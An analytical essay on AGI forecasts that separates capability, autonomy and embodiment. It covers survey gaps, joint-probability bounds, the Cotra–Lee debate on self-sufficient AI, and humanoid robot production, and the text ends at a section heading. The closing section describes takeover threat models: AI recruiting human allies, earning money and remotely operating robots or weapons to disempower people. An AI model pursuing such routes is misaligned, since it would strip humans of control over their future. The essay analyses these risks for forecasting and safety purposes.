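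The 56-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2042) and full automation of occupations (2098) makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts' definition only requires that people could build the machines.

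AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so no individual had to give contradictory answers. The word "task" may make people think of computer work, and "occupation" may make them think of nurses and plumbers. If so, the wording would introduce an effect of embodiment, but the survey doesn't test this, and AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, where people would want a human even if a machine were better.

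The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is broadly an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. Such an AI needs capability in one occupation, a lot of agency and the ability to work without human programmers, but it doesn't need a body. 80,000 Hours reports that an earlier version of the forecast, for "superhuman coders", gave roughly a 25% chance of arrival in 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

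Even this milestone is hard to recognise. One reader of the project's update argued that companies will pass through many degrees of partial automation, so it is unclear which point the forecast refers to. The reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches a set fraction of its payroll.

| Forecast | Capability and generality | Agency | Autonomy | Embodiment | Date or chance |
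|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four set tests | A little, in the game | Only during the tests | No | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Three set tests | Some, in the assembly | During the assembly | Yes, shown once | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Implied | Not stated | No | 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |
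| AI Impacts, every task | Every task | Implied | Yes ("unaided") | Yes, as worded | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Every occupation | Implied | Implied | Yes, as worded | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Programming | Yes | Yes, in programming | No | About 25% for 2027, in an early version |

Where these definitions include autonomy, they mean the ability to work without help. None requires that owners let a system work this way or that people actually delegate work to it.

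Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is unusual in forecasting AI's use separately from its capability. It gives a 50% chance that by 2034 an AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. The 2034 date alone therefore omits a delay of perhaps a decade before AI is used that widely.

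People comparing forecasts can easily overlook differences in definitions. 80,000 Hours lists the forecasting group Samotsvety as using the same definition of AGI as Metaculus, which requires a robot. But Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as arriving when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, which needs no robot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which charts how well-known forecasters have changed their minds, warns that individuals often use different definitions at different times. A forecaster's date on such a chart can therefore move even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

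### The latest of three dates

Suppose an event needs capability, autonomy and embodied skill all to reach some required level, and call the dates when they do so C, A and E. Here autonomy means that people really do leave the work to the system. The event happens on the latest of the three dates:

T = max(C, A, E)

For the event to happen by 2030, all three dates must fall by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives capability a 0.8 chance of arriving by then, autonomy 0.6 and embodied skill 0.2. These numbers are only illustrations. If the three are independent, meaning that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, the joint chance is:

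0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096

If the three conditions are not independent, their separate probabilities do not determine the chance that all three are met, but that chance cannot exceed the probability of the least likely condition. Suppose that, in 100 equally likely futures, capability arrives in time in 80, autonomy in 60 and embodied skill in 20. The chance of all three is then at most 0.2, which it reaches if all 20 futures with embodied skill also have capability and autonomy.

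The lowest value comes from counting failures. Capability is missing in 20 futures, autonomy in 40 and embodied skill in 80. That makes 140 failures, enough to spoil all 100 futures if they overlap as little as possible, so the joint chance could be 0. In general, for three conditions with chances p, q and r:

max(0, p + q + r − 2) ≤ joint chance ≤ min(p, q, r)

If the definition does not require embodiment, only the 20 and the 40 failures count. They rule out at most 60 of the 100 futures, so at least 40 meet the definition.

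| Needed by 2030 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and autonomy | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Capability, autonomy and embodied skill | 0 | 0.096 | 0.2 |

A forecaster with these beliefs who assumes independence could truthfully give a probability of 48% if their definition of AGI doesn't require a body, or about 10% if it does. The ranges of possible probabilities under the two definitions don't overlap, so the forecasts would differ under any assumption about dependence.

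The median date of a combined event can also be later than the median date of every condition. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all three are met by then is 12.5%. For the joint chance to reach 50%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. The latest of the three median dates is therefore too early an estimate for the combined event, unless one condition almost always comes last.

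The formula assumes that a condition stays met once a system has met it. This is reasonable for capability but less safe for autonomy, because an owner or a government can withdraw permission.

Some events have alternative criteria as well as required ones. Metaculus will accept a general system after a direct demonstration, a credible statement from its developers or a majority vote of a special committee, whichever comes first. Adding alternatives can only make the date earlier, unlike adding requirements, which can only delay it.

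### Multiplying as if independent

Multiplying the separate probabilities is simple, and it accounts for the fact that every condition has to hold, which people often forget. But many of the same companies, chips and research methods contribute to better reasoning, longer tasks and better robot control. Unusually fast progress in one dimension is therefore likely to come with fast progress in the others, so multiplying underestimates the chance that all the conditions hold.

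In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since 18% would be a fall for the experts. If the superforecasters had considered the two events independent, their estimate would have stayed at 8%. These forecasts reflect what people believe rather than how AI works, but for anyone who holds such beliefs, multiplying the unconditional probabilities would understate the chance of both events happening.

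The error from treating conditions as independent grows with the number of conditions, so a sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, if a forecast has ten steps and each is given a 90% chance, multiplying them gives a joint chance of 35%. If the same causes drive all ten steps, the true chance could be close to 90%.

It is better to ask for each chance on the assumption that the earlier conditions already hold:

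P(C, A and E) = P(C) × P(A, given C) × P(E, given C and A)

If capability has a chance of 0.8, autonomy 0.7 once capability has arrived, and embodied skill 0.3 once both have, the joint chance is about 0.17. These numbers are compatible with the original 0.6 for autonomy and 0.2 for embodied skill, but the result is well above the 0.096 obtained by multiplying the original chances. Using conditional chances can also give a lower result. If governments restricted very capable systems out of fear, capability would make autonomy less likely.

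### Letting the fastest curve stand for all

The opposite error is to extrapolate the dimension with the best data and treat the result as a forecast for all the dimensions combined. In the example, this would give a forecast of 0.8 for an event whose probability is at most 0.2.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) make a careful forecast that readers could easily misuse in this way. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers forecast that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most such tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030.

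The forecast covers only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, and success means work of minimally sufficient quality. It therefore does not imply that AI will do nine-tenths of all work by 2030. Much of a nurse's or an electrician's work is not in text form, and even an office job involves meetings, missing context and responsibility for mistakes.

Forecasts merge autonomy with capability even more often. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a personal forecast loosely based on the levels of Morris and colleagues, combines the two because its author thinks they correlate very strongly in practice. To reach one of its tiers, AI must beat over 90% of people at over 90% of tasks, including many physical ones, and human supervision must usually do more harm than good. The author gives AI a 30% chance of reaching this tier by the end of 2030.

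The author acknowledges that training on text, images and video may not produce the ability to do physical tasks, and may well have allowed for this in the 30% forecast. But readers can't tell how much of the remaining 70% is doubt about reasoning, robots or supervision, so they wouldn't know how far to raise the forecast if robots improved suddenly next year. Separate numbers for each would also make it easier to see where the author had been wrong.

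A forecast of when AI will be able to do a task does not predict when people will use it for that task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that hardware takes even longer than software to spread. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions arrived about 15 years later, and Microsoft adopted Linux, a free descendant of Unix, only in 2012.

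### When one dimension speeds up another

Conditional probabilities can account for correlation between the three dates, but reaching one milestone may also change how quickly the others arrive. An AI that automates research could design better robot policies and simulators, so the chance of skilled robots by 2030 depends heavily on whether that AI appears in 2027 or 2029. A single conditional probability averages over these cases.

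Suppose that, at the end of 2026, skilled household robots need six more years of work at the present pace, which would take until the end of 2032. If AI systems triple the speed of that work from the end of 2027, the remaining five years of work take 20 months, and the robots are ready in the summer of 2029.

The result changes if AI can speed up only half of the remaining work, such as programming and design, while trials with real objects take as long as before. The programming and design then take ten months and the trials two and a half years, so the robots arrive in the spring of 2031. Even if AI could do its half instantly, that would save only another ten months. Whether the robots arrive by 2030 depends mostly on how much of the work AI can speed up.

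This is a strong objection to fixed probabilities, and it favours earlier dates than past trends in robotics suggest. Language models already write control software for robots, so the effect is real, but its size is very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten calls AI's acceleration of its own development one of the biggest gaps in its forecast, since progress could speed up sharply or stall for lack of computing power. It adds that the AI Futures Project has done some of the best modelling of this process and still has low confidence in the results.

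Manufacturing also limits the effect, because people can copy software almost instantly but have to build each robot (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If a leap in robot ability caused demand to surge at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

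That estimate is for an expansion run by people. Capable robots could later speed it up by helping to build factories and other robots, though Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production. An event that needs one skilled robot could therefore happen years before one that needs millions, such as the arrival of self-sufficient AI.

A forecaster can include these effects by simulating many possible futures. Each run would draw a date for capable AI, use it to set the speed of work on robots, and record the date when every condition is met. The share of runs in which that date falls by 2030 is the joint probability. The method still relies on guesswork, but it requires the forecaster to state how strongly one dimension affects another.

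### Forecasting robots separately

In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of forecasting questions on the future of robotics alongside Denain and Rivière's report. Separate robotics forecasts are useful because forecasts on the general AI question change with progress in language models as well as in robotics. Readers can also check each robotics forecast as its result arrives.

Even a question about robots can combine several conditions. In *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, which may or may not belong to the series, Metaculus asks how US employment in these jobs will change from 2025. The copy that cites Rivière and Denain's study of robot abilities had 35 forecasters. Participants' reasons for their forecasts included humanoids that are not yet ready for mass use, companies that lease robots instead of selling them, military funding,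 and trade unions.

Only the first of these is about what robots can do. Employment could stay level while robots improved quickly, if unions resisted them or cheaper deliveries increased demand for movers. It could also fall in a recession with no robots involved. A better question for tracking embodied skill would be how often the best robot will complete an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home. Forecasters could answer that question twice, once with no added assumptions and once assuming that an automated coder exists by 2028. The difference between their answers would show how much they expect progress in software to speed up progress in robotics.

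## When AI could run the physical economy without people

Some forecasts are about milestones that require near-maximal capability, autonomy and embodied skill all at once. The most demanding is self-sufficient AI, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in January 2026. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

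Cotra chose such a drastic test because people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. Someone who thinks AGI already exists may still find it absurd that machines could carry on for centuries after the last person died.

### What the machines would have to keep running

| Aim | Work the machines would do without people |
|---|---|
| Stay switched on | Maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips, the buildings that house them and the robots that do the repairs |
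| Make more copies | Mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants |
| Keep growing | Find new energy sources and raw materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for threats such as geomagnetic storms |

The AI population could grow for a while without mining anything, because AI systems could make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, more copies would need more chips. Long-term growth would also require new science and technology.

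To run the physical economy without people, AI systems would need enough robots as well as the ability to do the work. If AI systems could run every power plant but people still did the maintenance, the grid might fail without them before AI systems had built enough robots to take over. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on four dates: those for capability, autonomy and embodied skill, and the date when enough robots are in place. It arrives on the latest of the four.

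Cotra expects people to hand over the work to AI quickly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she thinks they could take over the work of suppliers that move too slowly. This is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power grids, because a company that buys its supplier still depends on that supplier's suppliers.

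It may be hard to tell when AI passes the milestone, because the only direct test would be to remove everyone. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra later defined a more extreme milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She distinguishes three stages of automation by what would happen to a sector's output if people left it. At adequacy, machines can barely produce something on their own. Farming has not reached this stage, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

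Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production, which covers chips, power and everything else needed to make and run AI. A barely self-sufficient AI population might be far slower and clumsier than an economy that includes people. Cotra puts supremacy in AI production well past self-sufficiency. By then, people would only hinder work toward any physical goal with a measurable outcome, such as mining ore or launching a rocket, and every country would depend on a fully automated military.

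Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's robots need. She thinks reaching adequacy in production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

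Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

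Cotra and Lee disagree less about when AI will be intelligent enough than their dates suggest. According to Cotra, Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI has those abilities.

Cotra thinks robots' intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do, as she believes it did for self-driving cars. If so, smarter AI would make existing robots much more useful, and the remaining question would be how many robots there were. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a robot with all the characteristics of a human worker, Lee expects it to take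 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

Evidence from current robots supports Cotra's view of clumsiness, because people can often teleoperate a robot through chores that its own policy cannot do. It also supports Lee's view of endurance, because Unitree's G1 can work for at most 15 minutes before it has to pause.

Lee's main evidence is that earlier robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He also says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases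 correctly a decade ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Both cases are good evidence that a working robot can take many years to become common, but weaker evidence about how quickly much more profitable robots would spread. A robot that delivers lunch earns little per trip, whereas one that relieved a shortage of AI chips could earn its owner a great deal.

#### Unwritten knowledge and the incentive to automate

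Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a fault.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects much more intelligent systems to work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. But experimenting takes time, and if people vanished, the existing chips and power plants would be wearing out while the machines learned. Training in advance avoids that problem, but only for jobs that some company thought worth automating.

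Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing workers saves their wages but may not produce more chips. Cotra answered that the profit would come mainly from expansion, since AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity and that capacity isn't growing fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that building more chip factories would be profitable but suspected the real difficulty might be moving experts' knowledge to new places.

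Collier then raised the harder problem that a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, and nobody has a strong reason to automate every job at each of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together instead of one by one. Her forecast therefore depends on robots transferring their skills to new tasks. Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes is one of the best tests of transfer so far, but although the places and objects were new, the robots had practised all the tasks.

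#### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it works well as long as someone carries the parts to it. Companies would have little reason to automate that person's work too, because adding more machines and workers is usually cheaper.

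This is probably Lee's strongest argument, because self-sufficiency depends on the jobs that machines cannot do. If robots do 99% of the work in every mine and factory, and people disappear, output could stop entirely instead of falling by 1%.

Automating almost all of the work could also still leave many people necessary. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and the total amount of work stays the same, automating 99% of it would still leave 300,000 people necessary. Reducing that to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%.

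Cotra thinks a few thousand unskilled people, wearing head cameras and following AI instructions through earpieces, might be able to support millions of robots well before full self-sufficiency. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through people this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands, since the remaining tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one job, that person has to be there.

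#### Routes without humanoids

Robots may not be the only way for AI to run the physical economy without people. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would remove the need for millions of humanoids and their spare parts.

Lee doesn't rule this out, and thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way. But he compares it to building a real bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Building a finger that heals after a cut may similarly require technology that takes decades to develop. No existing trend measures progress on this route, so it does more to make the forecast uncertain than to support an early date.

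#### What each would watch

Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. She would push back her date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She also wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, record which steps people still do, and track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI.

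Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. Rapid growth in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they had clumsy hands, because people could give machines bigger knobs. But if specialised robots improved quickly while humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count automation by any kind of machine as progress.

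### How quickly factories could build the robots

Both would watch robot production. Denain and Rivière found that production of humanoid robots had grown much faster than that of other robots, but from a tiny base.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
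| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending these trends to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière do not trust that figure, because it is much easier to go from hundreds of robots to thousands than from 500,000 to a million. Customers have also bought most humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

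The supply of gearboxes would limit humanoid robot production first. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints need a precision gearbox, called a reducer, which trades speed for force. The humanoid design in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any.

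More skilful hands could make the shortage worse. Each hand in Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators, the motorised parts that produce movement. If other companies adopted similar hands, each humanoid might need at least three times as many reducers. Robots might need such hands to repair chipmaking machines, although they can do warehouse work without them.

Manufacturers can expand reducer production fairly easily because it doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A surge in demand could plausibly increase output 10- to 30-fold.

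New factories also take time to build. The fastest in China take six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes more than two years, although American companies have converted existing car plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

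Wars give some evidence of how much urgency can speed up production. American fighter aircraft output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold afterwards. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. From such cases, Denain and Rivière estimate that a sudden surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

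In their scenario, the surge comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is growing about 2.5-fold a year (doubling every nine months). The surge would raise that growth rate to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at those rates, factories would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

Their final estimate is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

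Whether that is enough depends on how many robots self-sufficiency requires. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, which factories could supply by the early 2030s in this scenario. Lee's 100 million would take longer. If factories made 3 million humanoids in 2031 and then doubled output every year, the total would pass 100 million during 2036, just after Cotra's ten years end. Even this timeline assumes robots become useful enough to trigger the surge by the end of 2027.

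It also assumes that no robots wear out. When production is steady, the number of working robots equals yearly output times their average working life in years. At 3 million a year, robots that last five years would give a workforce of 15 million, while robots that last a month would give 250,000. The repairs Lee is concerned about could therefore matter as much as manufacturing speed.

### What companies shipped in 2026

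Production continued to grow quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and projects more than 50,000 for the year. Growth from 16,000 in 2025 to that level would mean a doubling time of about seven months, slightly longer than before. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as more than 38,000. Reaching 50,000 would therefore require only 12,000 more in the last quarter, fewer than the 16,000 shipped in the third.

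Other counts differ. According to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 in the first half of the year and expected about 60,000 for the whole year. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) quotes a Chinese ministry official who put China's production at more than 40,000 by the end of June.

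The official may have included robots from earlier years or robots that had not yet shipped. Companies also disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots with wheels, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains. Small consumer models could make the definition matter even more. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT's total output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in the two weeks to 8 November. These robots start at about $3,000 and serve mainly as companions and assistants, so they add little to the workforce that could run a mine.

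Manufacturers' forecasts have been less reliable than the analysts'. In July, the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months, so it would have to ship more than 25,000 in the last three to reach the low end of that forecast.

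The robots' uses matter more for self-sufficiency than their exact number. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of them went to entertainment, research and producing training data, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint Research. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category may include robots that perform in shops and at events. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide visitors, and factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

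Toyota may change this. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on Nikkei Asia, says the Toyota group plans to put 400,000 humanoids into its factories, but gives no completion date. One model, ELEY, has wheels and two-fingered arms and learns by watching employees. Toyota says the robots will work alongside people instead of replacing them, which is closer to Lee's expectation than to Cotra's.

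Market forecasts for 2030 are well below Denain and Rivière's scenario. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million. Both imply that production will double about once a year from 2025. At that rate, there would probably be too few robots for self-sufficiency by 2030, even if they were intelligent enough.

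### A robot economy directed by AI

In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI takes over the economy's expansion after automating AI research. The scenario's creators call much of it guesswork. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Rodriguez (2025) interviewed one of them about why a robot economy might follow within months.

Kokotajlo expects the owner of such an AI to buy car factories or partner with them, because cars and robots use similar parts and materials. At first, millions of people would do the physical work. They would need no experience, because AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. AI systems in data centres would also steer robots' arms directly. The robots would then build mines, machine tools and factories, which would produce more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the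 Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats it as a separate stage from the rapid improvement of AI itself.

Kokotajlo thinks this transformation could be about five times faster than American mobilisation in the Second World War. If five years of growth at the rate of wartime fighter production happened in one year, output would rise about 170-fold. Humanoid production that started at 200,000 a year would reach 34 million a year after twelve months. That is more than twice the figure that Denain and Rivière think would take unusual luck to reach in three years.

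Car factories could provide much of the space, since humanoid robot factories make about as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars. Reducers would be harder to obtain. A superintelligent AI might redesign the robots to need fewer of them, but someone would still have to build and test the new design.

Kokotajlo also points out that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in hours, so physics allows a self-reproducing economy to grow that fast. He presents this as an upper limit, not as evidence that factories could soon come close. Grass grows new cells from air, water and sunlight, while a robot economy needs mines, smelters and thousands of different parts.

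### Hardware tests that AI cannot skip

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that accounts like Kokotajlo's skip the hardest steps, since engineers have to test robots in the real world. AI could improve simulations and training methods, but the robot's body would still limit what it could do. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree hand has 94 touch sensors. The average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while one of the most advanced robot hands can carry only 4 kilograms.

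Engineers are working on artificial skin, synthetic muscles and joints that need fewer gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts for these, but simulation cannot fully replace a month of hard use. If each new robot hand needs a month-long wear test, engineers can complete at most 12 rounds a year, even if AI designs each version instantly. They could learn more from each round by testing thousands of versions at once, so the wear test limits the number of rounds but does not directly limit the rate of progress.

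Learning on the job may impose a similar limit. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. Companies must wait for those cases to occur, and people may not want to be exposed to the system's mistakes while it learns.

A reader of Inference Magazine objects that superintelligent AI would not need a new control policy for every robot. People can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot in hours, so a system that could not do the same would hardly count as superintelligent. The reader remembers a video, perhaps ten years old, of a teleoperated robot cleaning a messy house. The objection answers the shortage of robot training data well, but it does not address hardware limits such as the robot's poor sense of touch and the short life of its elbow joint. Today's language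 models also respond too slowly to control a robot's balance directly.

Another reader expects people to do the physical work at first, while better robots, factories and research gradually speed one another up until people are no longer needed. Kokotajlo's plan also begins with human workers. Having AI direct them is the most believable part of his forecast, because it needs no new robot hardware and could expand industry quickly. But an economy that relied on those workers would stop if they died, so very rapid industrial growth could begin years before AI became self-sufficient.

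## What each dimension adds to near-term risk

An AI system does not have to be advanced in every dimension to do serious harm. Someone trying to build a weapon can do the physical work and may want only expert advice, which a chatbot with no body and little autonomy could provide. A household robot could knock a child down the stairs without having any expertise. The table below gives judgements, rather than measurements, of what an AI system needs to cause each of five kinds of harm.

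| Harm | Capability | Agency | Autonomy | Embodiment | Conditions outside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a weapon maker | Expert in one field | Little | Little | None; a person does the physical work | Materials, equipment and manual skill |
| Cyberattack | Expert in one field | High, unless people plan each step | Little if people direct it, high if agents act alone | None | Network access and weak defences |
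| Mass persuasion | Good at writing and conversation | Little | Little | None | A way to reach large audiences |
| Robot accident | Very little; clumsiness makes it likelier | Little | Enough that nobody checks each movement | Required | People nearby |
| Lasting loss of human control | Very high in many fields | High | High | Required only if AI is to manage without people | Safeguards fail and people cannot regain control |

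Of the five risks, only robot accidents always require a body. They are also the only risk that greater skill makes less likely, at least per hour of use, because a robot that recognises a child and moves precisely will have fewer collisions.

Mass persuasion requires neither a body nor much autonomy. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, warns that AI could flood public discussion with false and manipulative material until people cannot tell what is real. A chatbot can write such material one prompt at a time if people do the planning and distribution.

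The chapter suggests asking three questions about any harm: whether very capable, autonomous and general AI would make it possible in a new way or on a new scale, whether anyone would gain from causing it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. The last two answers depend on people, so the same model can be more dangerous in one country than in another.

### "Robots lag, so the risk is low"

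One argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next few years has three premises: catastrophe requires physical action, AI can act physically only through robots, and robots are far behind software. If all three were true, the risk would be low.

Whether catastrophe requires physical action depends on the kind of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but lose any real influence over the future. Extinction would need a physical cause, but disempowerment might not, because people could hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. Delegation that people can still reverse does not meet the definition.

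AI can affect the physical world without using robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies, earn money, and remotely operate robots and military equipment. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

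Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, describes several cases in which people came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to do what they thought it wanted. At least one led to an alleged wrongful-death case against an AI company. These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can influence what individuals do, but not that it can organise a group to carry out a plan.

Acting through people is also less reliable than acting through a machine. As Coefficient Giving points out, the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or call the police. This is a serious obstacle for an AI pursuing a goal that nobody shares, but it matters much less in cases of misuse, where someone who already wants to do harm asks the AI for help.

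Robots lag much more at handling objects than at moving around. Drones are already common, and they can be dangerous without handling objects. Coefficient Giving thinks robots far short of an army could pose catastrophic risks if they could attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory by themselves. Running a laboratory would require the careful handling that robots still do badly, but an attack might not.

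### An attack without a body

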